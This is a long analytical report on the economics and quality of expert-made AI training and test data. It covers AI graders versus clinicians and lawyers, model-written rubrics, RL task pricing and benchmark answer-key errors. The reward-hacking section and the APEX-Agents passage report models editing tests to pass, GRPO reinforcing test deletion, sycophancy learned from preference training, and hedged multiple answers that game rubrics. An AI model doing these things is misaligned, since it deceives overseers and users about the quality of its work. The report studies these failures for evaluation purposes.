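Some studies report that AI graders agree with experts better than experts agree with each other. In *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, a panel of three AI judges reached a kappa of 0.73 with individual clinicians, who reached 0.64 with one another. A panel has an advantage in this comparison even if its members are no better than the clinicians. Suppose every judge, human or AI, is right about 80% of yes-or-no criteria and makes independent mistakes. Two clinicians then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A majority of three AI judges is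 right 89.6% of the time and agrees with a clinician

0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 ≈ 74%

of the time. *DistressBench* also chose its panel as the best of 455 possible ones, using the same clinicians' labels. Its developers accordingly do not treat the result as evidence that the panel is more expert.

AI judges' mistakes are also correlated. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 errors that a cheaper, specialised judge made on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were unrelated. Adding judges therefore removes less error than the formula suggests.

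A grader can also reach high agreement with doctors by approving nearly everything. *MAM-AI* (2026) chose its grader using another set of HealthBench answers, in which doctors had marked 77% of criteria as met. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time and catch no faults. GPT-5 was too strict, and the share of criteria it marked as met was nearly 19 percentage points lower than the doctors' share.

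The bias also varies between studies. Four AI judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, while the AI jury in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) was consistently stricter than panels of experts. A lab that wants to use an AI grader in a new speciality therefore has to measure the grader's bias there.

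### AI graders and lawyers

Legal answers are harder to grade than diagnoses because more than one may be defensible. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviewed tests of AI graders on open-ended legal answers, mostly exam essays or model-written work, and found that a rubric written for the specific task does the most to make AI graders agree with human ones.

In grading German law exams, GPT-5 agreed more closely with human graders when it had both the sample solution and the marking scheme than when it had neither. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises small differences less than large ones, rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. The public law result equals the agreement between the instructor and the assistants, but there were only 16 scripts. The same documents reduced GPT-5.1's agreement with the human graders, so the benefit may not carry over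 even to the next version of a model.

On American legal research questions, AI graders applying lawyers' rubrics agreed with the majority of three lawyers at a kappa of about 0.72, while the lawyers agreed with each other at 0.64. This comparison favours the AI in the same way as the one in *DistressBench*, but here the panel is human.

The failures matter more to a lab that wants to train on the grades. In a Polish study, an AI grader gave three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100, although it had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. Examiners had given the same judgments 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. In a Thai study, three examiners disagreed on points the grading rules did not cover, and none of the 26 AI graders reproduced the minority's defensible view. A model trained on such grades could learn that a fundamental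 error loses few points, or that an unusual but sound argument is wrong.

The rubric itself may sometimes be the problem. In another study, researchers produced answers to law-firm tasks at three quality levels and had lawyers grade them. When the lawyers compared answers in pairs, their rankings closely matched the intended order, with a correlation of 0.91. When they scored answers to the same tasks with rubrics, the correlation was 0.15. GPT-5.4 also agreed more with the lawyers' rankings when it compared pairs (0.38) than when it used the rubric (0.20), but neither figure is high. Nagl points out that real answers differ in which issues they cover, and that a rubric captures those differences better than the artificial quality levels did.

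Comparisons in the natural sciences are harder to find, and one of the nearest is in medical research. In *POET* (2026), clinicians rated how closely suggested entry criteria for clinical trials matched the real ones, and an AI judge gave the same rating 77% of the time. That figure covers only the 145 of 200 ratings on which the clinicians agreed, so it leaves out the difficult ones.

### Can a model write the rubric?

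If models could write good rubrics and also apply them, a lab could remove experts from grading altogether. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, put the cost of a rubric at $29.50 when a clinician writes it and two cents when OpenAI's o3 does. At those rates, 100,000 rubrics would cost $2.95 million from clinicians and $2,000 from o3.

One study compared rubrics written by clinicians and by o3 for grading software that turns recorded consultations into medical notes. Two clinicians and o3 each wrote a rubric for 823 cases, and an AI grader used the rubrics to rank ten versions of each note. For the first four versions of the software, the rankings from the two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other better than with those from o3's. For the last three, the rankings from o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' at least as well as the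 clinicians' agreed with each other.

The change was partly a measurement effect, because the notes had improved so much that most scored near the maximum. That made them hard for anyone to rank, and the clinicians agreed with each other less. Their agreement with o3's rankings held steady or rose slightly, so o3's rubrics seem to have been useful. Canvas Medical, which makes the software, funded the study and benefits if cheap evaluation works. The clinicians also had difficulty writing rubrics. Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics created passed a test of whether the AI grader consistently scored the clinician's favourite note above the worst one.

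A more demanding test gave a very different result. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose 1,147 difficult pairs of answers to questions about subjects such as coding, science and safety. In many pairs, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Seven models tried to pick the better answer with no rubric, with one they had written themselves, and with one written by people. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models.

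| Model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven models were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with rubrics they generated themselves. Generating more rubrics per question or revising them repeatedly did not close the gap. The models could apply good criteria but often failed to generate them. For example, one user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required asking for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded an answer that assumed 3%.

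The two studies are compatible if models write good rubrics when the source material contains the requirements. A medical note has to reflect what the patient and doctor said, and o3 had the transcript. In the savings question, by contrast, the grader had to notice what was missing. Much of what a lawyer adds to a contract rubric also depends on noticing what is missing, such as the fact that the termination fee applies even if the software does not work. Doctors' rubrics contain similar details, and *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models failed to reproduce their fine-grained clinical criteria. However, all the models in *RubricBench* are at least nine months old, so the gap may now be smaller.

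Models can also write a first draft for an expert to correct. When people revised model-written rubrics for *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, they mostly made vague or permissive criteria stricter. GPT-5.1's unrevised rubrics were similar enough to the revised ones that the developers used them to label data at scale.

### Training on AI grades

Training a model on a rubric is a harder test of the rubric than using it to rank finished answers, and there is less direct evidence from training. In *Autodata*, RL on legal questions with AI-written rubrics substantially improved a small model's score on PRBench, whose rubrics came from lawyers. This is the best sign so far that a lab can train on legal rubrics without paying a lawyer for each one, although a model did the final grading.

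*Autorubric* (2026) kept the experts' criteria and replaced only the grader. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 320 prompts, with Gemini scoring the answers. Grading for fifty training steps cost only about $12, and the model's average score on other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The developers used those same prompts to pick the best of ten checkpoints, so the true gain may be smaller and is less certain than the low cost of grading.

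A model can also learn grading criteria from work that experts have already published. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model writes rubrics that distinguish expert text, such as sections of academic papers, from a model's attempts at the same kind of text. The writing model trains against those rubrics, and the process repeats until the rubrics no longer distinguish the two. The method's developers report large gains in writing quality. This approach requires no newly paid experts, but it does require existing expert work, and negotiation files and patient records are mostly private. Rubrics that identify well-written papers may also fail to detect faulty experiments.

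### Which expert work can models take over?

The evidence supports using models in place of lay labellers for ordinary conversation and short summaries, at least when training small models. It also supports having a model apply an expert's rubric to large numbers of answers, provided that experts score a sample in each new field. For example, in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), doctors rated reports on 110 difficult medical cases, and the researchers used the ratings to calibrate an AI judge. The judge then graded 3,040 reports on 190 other cases, so the doctors' work did not grow with each report.

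Experts are harder to replace when a rubric depends on noticing an unstated requirement, or when one error should outweigh everything else in an answer. Labs also have the most reason to hire specialists instead of crowd workers in these cases. A lab can still cut costs by having a model draft the rubric and paying the expert to look for what the model missed.

The largest gap concerns the two oldest products, demonstrations and preference pairs. None of these studies spent equal sums on expert-made and AI-made versions of either and then compared the models trained on them. Repeating the Georgia Tech experiment with 10,000 pairs from lawyers would cost about $83,000 at $8.33 a pair, which is not expensive by a lab's standards. Other lawyers would have to judge the results, since an AI judge might make the same mistakes that the first group was hired to correct.

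## Why do labs pay hundreds or thousands of dollars for one reinforcement learning task?

A reinforcement learning (RL) task keeps costing a lab money after it is bought, because the model attempts it dozens of times in each training run and the lab pays for that computing whether or not the model learns anything. Training on a demonstration the lab has already bought costs very little. Most RL tasks sold for $200 to $2,000 at the start of 2026, according to Barber and Denain, and some sellers argue that cheaper ones cost labs more in the end because they waste computing.

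### Learning from differences in score

DeepSeek trained its R1 model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many developers of open models have since adopted. Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works. The model attempts the same task several times, from a handful to hundreds, and training compares the scores within the group. In the usual version, attempt i gets the weight

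Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is the attempt's score, m is the average score in the group and s is the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

Suppose a model tries to negotiate the clinics' software contract 64 times, and the grader gives 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Successes in 64 attempts | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure |
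|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +7.9 | −0.13 |
| 32 | +1 | −1 |
| 63 | +0.13 | −7.9 |
| 64 | 0 | – |

A single success has a large weight, so the model can learn a lot from something it rarely gets right. But if all 64 attempts fail or all 64 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Patel and Kourabi expect frontier labs to keep using private versions of an older method, PPO, which compares each attempt with a predicted score instead of a group average. The model also learns little from a task with a predictable result under PPO.

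If attempts are independent, a model with a 2% pass rate has about a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, while a model with a 0.1% pass rate has about a 6% chance. At 0.1%, the lab would need about 690 attempts for an even chance of a success. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, gives the rule of thumb that an ideal task is one the model usually fails on a single attempt but passes once or twice in 16.

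Finding tasks in this range can take a lot of computing. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question–answer pairs in one RL stage for its Qwen3 model, but the questions had to be new to the model, as hard as possible without being beyond it, and spread over many subfields. Patel and Kourabi point out that producing such a set requires extensive filtering and many trial attempts. Alibaba then ran another RL stage in more than 20 domains. It did not publish the number of examples, but Patel and Kourabi believe the number was much larger.

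### The compute-waste argument

In August 2025 one of these sellers, Mechanize, estimated how much a lab would soon spend on computing for each task. It started with xAI's price for Grok 4, which was $15 per million output tokens. A lab that uses its chips for training can't sell the output they would otherwise produce, so Mechanize used the selling price as the cost.

In the company's experience, attempts at the hardest RL tasks already averaged around 100,000 tokens. Transcripts were growing about fivefold a year, so it expected half a million tokens within a year. It assumed 64 attempts per task, the number it says DeepSeek used for R1:

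500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 = $480 per training run

Labs also reuse tasks, both in research and in training the models they release. Five uses bring the computing cost to $2,400. Mechanize argues that a lab that spends this much on computing and only $100 on the task is economising on the wrong thing, because good training needs both.

The argument depends on how much more often the expensive tasks are sound. Here a sound task is one whose difficulty suits the model and whose grader gives correct scores. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30% of $100 tasks are sound, compared with 90% of $2,000 tasks. If the lab trains on everything it buys, each sound task costs

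(price + computing) / share of tasks that are sound

| Computing per task | Cost per sound task, buying at $100 | Cost per sound task, buying at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $500 | $2,278 |
| $850 | $3,167 | $3,167 |
| $2,400 | $8,333 | $4,889 |

Expensive tasks are the better purchase only when computing costs more than $850 per task. This calculation assumes that all sound tasks are equally useful. Mechanize would object that cheap tasks also tend to resemble one another and give less informative scores, which would lower the break-even point.

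### How much the computing really costs

Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 may be too high. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that the computing for a hard software task costs $10 to $1,000. He assumed 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to a dollar each, while Mechanize's figures imply $7.50 per attempt. In the comments, he added that many tasks are smaller than those Mechanize had in mind, and that developers' prices for output can easily be three times their computing costs. Dividing $2,400 by three gives $800, just below the break-even point in the example.

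The length of each attempt matters as much as the price per token. Claude Fable 5 produced about 117,000 tokens per task on Harvey's legal tests, less than a quarter of what Mechanize forecast for RL. At that length and $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts in each of five runs would cost about $560. But a reader replying to Greenblatt pointed out that attempts at hard software tasks often take millions of tokens. At two million tokens each, the same 320 attempts would cost $9,600.

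A reader of the copy on Redwood Research's blog thought Greenblatt's estimate was 10 to 100 times too low, because a training run might involve 10,000 attempts. But that number seems to cover the whole run, and a lab would normally spread those attempts over many tasks.

The number of times a lab will use a task is also uncertain. Mechanize calls five a conservative assumption, but a lab has no reason to reuse a task that its next model nearly always passes. If a task stops being useful after two runs, the lab spends $960 on computing for it, even at Mechanize's price.

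Foody says Mercor spent about $500,000 on computing, or $278 per task, to train GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on 1,800 professional tasks. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. The training tasks came from the same collection as the test, so the gain would probably be smaller on other legal work, though Foody says the model also improved on other benchmarks. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the computing. Saving computing is therefore a poor reason for a company training an open model to buy expensive tasks, though a frontier lab's flagship model may cost much more to run.

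### Discarding bad tasks early

Before training, a lab can run a few attempts at each task it buys and discard the tasks that look unsound. At Mechanize's prices, 16 trial attempts cost $120.

In the earlier example, with $2,400 of computing per task, a trial that caught every unsound task would lower the cost per sound task to $3,133 for the cheap tasks and $4,756 for the expensive ones. The cheap tasks would then be the better purchase despite the high cost of computing. If the trial caught only half of the unsound tasks, the costs would be $5,933 and $4,889, and the expensive tasks would be the better purchase. The cheap tasks are better if the trial catches more than about 70% of the unsound ones. A lab can also treat the first training run as a trial and drop any task that taught the model nothing, which might reduce the computing wasted on such a task from $2,400 to $480.

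Trial attempts are good at exposing tasks that are much too easy or much too hard, but they can miss a faulty grader, because a task with a faulty grader can still have an ideal pass rate.

### When the grader rewards the wrong thing

Reward hacking is older than language models. Patel and Kourabi describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down.

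Coding models can cheat by changing the tests, a form of reward hacking. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the test file to make every test pass instead of fixing the code. Anthropic had identified the problem, but its partial remedies did not stop it. For Claude 4, Anthropic improved the training environments, clarified the reward signals and added monitoring, which significantly reduced reward hacking.

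GRPO can make a model cheat more often. Suppose a model attempts a bug fix 64 times and never finds the bug, but in two attempts it deletes the failing test, and the grader accepts this. Those two attempts each get a weight of +5.6 and the 62 failures each get −0.18, so training makes the model more likely to delete tests. Judged by scores alone, this looks like a good task with a 3% pass rate. But it is worse than a task that teaches nothing, because the lab is paying to train its model to cheat.

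Open-ended work has similar problems. OpenAI used RL on users' preferences for GPT-4o, and Patel and Kourabi partly blame this for the model's sycophancy. Users liked flattering answers, so the model learned to flatter. A grader could similarly overrate a contract memo because it praises the client's negotiating position.

Graders can also fail good work. Mechanize's *What working at Mechanize is like* describes a task that told a model to push its finished code to the main branch. The model made its own copy of the repository and pushed the code to the main branch there, but the grader checked only the original repository and gave it zero. Another grader required a parameter name that the model had no way of knowing. In training, such graders would teach the model to avoid reasonable solutions.

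To limit these errors, Mechanize combines ordinary software tests with an AI grader that uses a rubric. The tests are reliable, but they work only if the task's instructions are very specific. The AI grader can accept different solutions, but it may score the same work differently each time. The company also reads many attempts and expects each task to come with an explanation of why leading models fail it, so that it doesn't mistake its own errors for a model's weakness.

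Mercor scores ten attempts by the model its customer wants to improve, then has AI systems and people check that the scores match the task's goal. This should catch common errors, but if the model uses a trick in one attempt out of 50, there is only about an 18% chance that the ten attempts will include it. Five training runs with 64 attempts each will almost certainly include it, so checks before training cannot replace reading some of the attempts during training.

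Barber and Denain report that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the year before their interviews, but buyers still ranked it as a top concern.

### What it costs to make a good task

At Mechanize, one engineer builds a task from start to finish in about a week. Engineers write little code and mostly direct coding agents. They spend most of their time checking and revising the grader. Mechanize advertises salaries of $300,000 to $400,000 for this job, so a week's work costs roughly $6,000 to $8,000. The company would lose money at $2,000 per task unless it sold each one several times.

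*Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025), written by the founders of Mechanize, argues that building these tasks needs full-time specialists because even highly skilled contractors lack the necessary context if they work only occasionally. It gives law as an example of work that a simple scoring script can't judge, since a good lawyer has to build persuasive arguments and fit them to the case.

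Mercor relies on contractors instead. Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that a task requiring ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before any margin. A price of $2,000 would leave the company a 25% margin, slightly below its overall gross margin. He also said Mercor considers how much an improvement is worth to the customer, so the price of a task depends on more than labour.

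These figures allow a rough check of Mechanize's August 2025 forecast that within about a year, labs would probably spend a few thousand dollars per task to train their flagship models. After mid-2026, Foody gave $2,000 as an example price and a range of $50 to $10,000. SemiAnalysis analysts said in 2026 that good software-engineering tasks were selling for more than $10,000.

The forecast was therefore right about the best tasks but is unproven for the average task, because nobody has published an average price. Greenblatt had thought Mechanize overstated spending on the average environment by a factor of perhaps ten or more, but found it more plausible that labs would pay that much for some high-quality environments.

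Mechanize also predicted that labs would move from contractors to full-time specialists, but this does not seem to have happened. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 4,800 full-time workers, and the total was still growing.

Tasks may become more expensive as they get longer. Foody expects labs to start buying tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours to complete. An expert could write such a task without doing all of that work, but checking the grader would take longer, and each of the model's attempts would use more compute.

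### Why labs still need many tasks

A few hundred excellent tasks would not be enough for a large training run. Suppose a run has 2,000 steps and uses 100 tasks in each. If the lab had 1,000 tasks, the model would train on each one 200 times and would probably master or memorise many of them long before the end. With 40,000 tasks, it would train on each one five times.

A lab with a fixed budget must choose between more environments and more expensive ones. Greenblatt calculated that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, a million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. Buying the most environments is best only if they are sound and differ enough for a model to learn different things from them. Greenblatt expected developers to make many environments in batches by varying some details, which spreads the cost of careful work but makes the environments more alike.

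*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a 2026 overview, argues that people cannot write enough tasks by hand. It says a benchmark usually has between a few dozen and a few hundred handwritten tasks, enough to measure a model but far too few to train one. This shortage is a bigger obstacle for universities than for frontier labs. Foody says some labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, they would cost $100 million, or 60% of what Mercor billed in June 2026, so many of these tasks probably cost less.

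Software can produce coding tasks in similar numbers. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, which creates tasks by adding bugs to working programs. A language model may add a subtle mistake to one function or undo a programmer's earlier improvement. Simpler software can swap the two branches of an if-statement or delete a loop. SWE-smith then combines some of these bugs into harder tasks that involve several files. It keeps a bug only if the bug makes at least one of the program's existing tests fail.

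The method produces many tasks from one repository, including in parts of the program where nobody has recorded a bug. But a model trained only on such tasks might become good at reversing artificial changes and remain poor at finding the mistakes programmers make. Tasks made from real fixes are more realistic, but suitable fixes are much rarer. Kourabi and Patel suggest using both, which they believe is close to what frontier labs do. Buying as many tasks as DeepSeek extracted from GitHub for V3.2 would have cost $49 million at $2,000 each.

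Model-generated tasks in law and finance usually need a rubric instead of tests, and Foody doubts that a model can write a reliable one for its own training. He says that if a lab wanted to improve Claude Fable, Fable might get half of the criteria about its own mistakes wrong, which would be too unreliable for training. Foody has a commercial interest in this view, since Mercor sells the human-written alternative. He accepts that a weaker model can learn from tasks written by a stronger one.

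Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) provides evidence that generated tasks can work outside coding. The company, which develops AI for office work, generated tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations and used them for RL on GLM-5.3 Flash, an open model. The model improved by an average of 4.1 points across the six benchmarks of professional work that the company tried, with gains on all six, and produced 6.5% fewer tokens. On the company's own test, it outscored Claude Fable 5 and cost 13 cents per task, compared with $8.19 for Fable.

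Mercor's larger gain of almost 22 points in corporate law is not comparable with Ultramarine's, because the two results come from different models and tests, and GLM-4.7 started from a very low score. Neither company trained the same model on equally expensive sets of expert-made and generated tasks. Still, Ultramarine's improvement on all six benchmarks is evidence that a lab doesn't need an expert to write every task, at least when it is training a model that is weaker than the best ones.

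Many tasks combine both approaches. For Mercor's legal environment, lawyers from large firms described a case based on a project they had worked on and outlined the emails and files it should contain. AI models then helped fill in the documents, and the lawyers wrote the criteria for judging the answers. The generated documents give the agent more to search through, and the lawyers spend their time on the questions and grading, which Foody considers the hardest parts to automate.

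## Why does expert-made test data matter, and how good is it?

A lab needs a separate set of test questions to tell whether its training tasks worked. It also uses test scores to decide what data to order next and which version of a model to release. Customers use published scores to choose between labs.

These decisions can depend on very few test tasks. Artificial Analysis ranks models with an index that combines nine tests. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* reports that one of them, the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, counts for 15% of the total, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists only 132 tasks in it. If the score is the share of tasks passed, each task changes a model's overall rating by about 0.11 points. A lab could spend millions of dollars on coding data because its model failed a few dozen tasks.

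### What a wrong answer key does to a score

A training set can contain many errors and still be useful. The thousand solutions that Muennighoff and colleagues chose improved their model greatly, although a grader marked only about half of the answers correct. Errors do more damage in a test, because its answers define what counts as success.

Suppose a share e of a test's answer keys is wrong. A model with true accuracy a then scores

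(1 − e)a + em

where m is how often the model gives the same wrong answer as a wrong key. The table compares two strong models on a test with 10% wrong keys.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 98% | 94% | A leads by 4 points |
| Score if neither model ever matches a wrong key | 88.2% | 84.6% | A leads by 3.6 points |
| Score if B matches half of the wrong keys | 88.2% | 89.6% | B leads by 1.4 points |

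In the second row the gap barely changes, but the scores are still misleading. Model A makes a third as many mistakes as B but appears to make three quarters as many. About five in six of A's answers marked wrong are actually right, so a lab that buys data to fix those failures would waste most of its money.

In the third row, the worse model, B, scores higher. B needs to match only 36% of the wrong keys to tie. It could match them if the test's answers leaked into its training data, or if it repeats a common misconception that the question writers held. Wrong keys matter less when models score 30%, because most of the answers marked wrong are then actually wrong.

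### How OpenAI and Mercor built their tests

OpenAI built GDPval to measure how well models do the work of well-paid professions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy, all with work done mostly on a computer. People who applied to write tasks needed at least four years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Fewer than a tenth were accepted.

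Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work a professional produced in response. A generalist checked that the task followed the rules, someone in the same occupation checked that it was realistic and possible, and a third reviewer worked with the task's author on revisions. Each task received at least three human reviews, and the average was five.

Experts in the occupation grade a model by comparing its work with the professional's, without being told which is which. They may sometimes guess which is the model's, because OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The first review of a task took an expert 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at median wages. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, so grading one model could cost up to about $170,000. They also trained an AI grader,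 which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The AI grader was less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because it was an OpenAI model too and favoured their style.

Mercor's APEX tests use rubrics instead. Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues (2025) describe the first test, now called APEX-1, in *The AI Productivity Index*. They recruited 137 experts through Mercor's own platform. Candidates had an interview, then a paid assessment of how well they wrote prompts and rubrics. Reviewers approved each prompt before the expert wrote its rubric, then reviewed the rubric.

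APEX-Agents tests agents on longer tasks that involve several applications. Professionals spend five to ten days building a "world", the files and messages of an invented project, and then write tasks that use it. Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents* reports an average of about four criteria per task, and the agent must meet all of them to pass.

| | GDPval | APEX-1 | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | 44 occupations | Banking, consulting, law, medicine | Banking, consulting, law |
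| Items | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 400, all hidden | 480 at first, 240 since September 2026 |
| Experts' experience | 14 years on average | At least 7 years on average | At least 10 years |
| Time a professional would need | About 7 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare model and human work | AI judge with an expert rubric | AI judge with an expert rubric |
| Early top score | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 67.0% (GPT-5, November 2025) | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) |
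| Top score in Mercor's runs, 22 November 2026 | 88.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 81.1% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

The recent scores come from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, and only those for APEX-1 are roughly comparable with the earlier ones. The 47.6% on GDPval is the share of tasks on which experts judged the model's work at least as good as the professional's, whereas Mercor used an AI judge on 213 of the public tasks, according to its *Benchmarking methodology*. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reported the share of its benchmark's tasks that were passed in full. Mercor now also publishes the average share of criteria met, which is always at least as high, so the 84.2% and the earlier 24.0% may not measure the same thing.

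High scores also depend on how much detail the prompts include. GDPval's prompts describe the whole job, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. Whole freelance projects are even harder. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the human's work on only 15.8% of them, although its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 86.6% in Mercor's run of GDPval.

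Rubrics have their own weaknesses. In July 2026 Mercor found that models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one. The rubrics checked only whether the right answer appeared, so a model doing a banking task could report one valuation based on the median and another based on the mean and get full credit. According to *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026), experts then audited the tasks three times to make sure each had a single answer, and Mercor kept 80 in each field. A new AI judge gives no credit for hedged answers.

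The new judge catches far more hedging, but it also wrongly fails 8.0% of criteria, up from 5.3%. With four criteria per task and independent errors, even a perfect agent would pass only 0.92⁴, or 72%, of tasks. The real effect is probably smaller. GPT-6 Astra passed 56.3% of tasks in all four attempts, which would be very unlikely if the judge failed correct work at random. The judge's errors may be concentrated in a few tasks, or be rarer in ordinary grading than in the sample Mercor used to check it.

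### The disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025 as a very hard academic test. Epoch AI reports that nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The final version has 2,500 questions.

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*). The test's makers then checked a health-focused subset themselves and put the error rate at 18%, or 25% under a different way of counting experts' disagreements.

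One cause was hurried review. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its answer fully. At $100 an hour, two more hours of expert time on each of the 2,500 questions would have cost $500,000, as much as the prizes.

The selection process also favoured errors. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results* says the makers collected more than 70,000 trial questions and sent human reviewers 13,000 that leading models had got wrong. A model will nearly always "fail" a question whose answer key is wrong. If 3% of the 70,000 had wrong keys and all of those reached the reviewers, they would make up 16% of the 13,000. The same thing can happen when a lab pays only for tasks that its current model fails.

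The most thorough audit is Alibaba's *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside experts checked every question, and the researchers compared the answers with repeated attempts by several AI models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Nearly three quarters of the questions were therefore corrected or left uncertain, but not all of these had wrong answers, because some corrections concerned notation or the explanation behind an answer.

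Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected test. They gained 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. If their scores on the other questions barely changed, these gains imply that about a quarter of the questions were faulty. However, the auditors used models' answers as evidence, so the corrected answer keys may favour answers that models already give.

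The original makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. In Artificial Analysis' October 2026 tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, compared with 57.4% on the original's text questions in Mercor's November run. The gap may be partly due to better answer keys, but HLE-Diamond also has a different mix of subjects and includes 272 questions with images.

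Errors in HLE did little harm in early 2025, when the best models scored below 10%, but they matter much more now that scores are higher. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools, in November 2026. HLE's makers found that 18% of the answer keys in its health-focused subset were wrong. If the same share is wrong across the whole test, a model that never errs would score about 82%.

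### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the description and the code, and hidden software tests check its solution. To improve quality, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, with three reviewers per problem, and kept the 500 that seemed fair.

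OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In about a third of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected working fixes over details that nobody had specified. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the description. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad. For example, one description mentioned a single bug in a mathematics function, but the tests also covered two other bugs that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

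OpenAI also found that models had been trained on answers to the problems. It used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions, in some cases word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention. It had learned the parameter from the project's later release notes.

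The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the test, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had estimated, and the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98.2% in Mercor's November run, so it must have passed at least 73 of them. Memory of the published fixes is likely part of the explanation, though a better model may also be better at guessing what a project's tests will require. The score is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new bug.

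FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, addresses both problems. Its tasks are private, so models are less likely to have seen the solutions. It also grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. In the first version, which had 150 tasks written by maintainers, this depended on whether the code worked, had suitable tests, followed the project's conventions and avoided unrelated changes. A good fix need not be marked down for an unexpected function name, and a working fix can still fail if the code is messy.

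Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, so models still have room to improve on the test. But the test has only 132 tasks, so if two models score near 50%, a gap of less than about 12 points could plausibly be due to chance.

### How much work do the tests cover?

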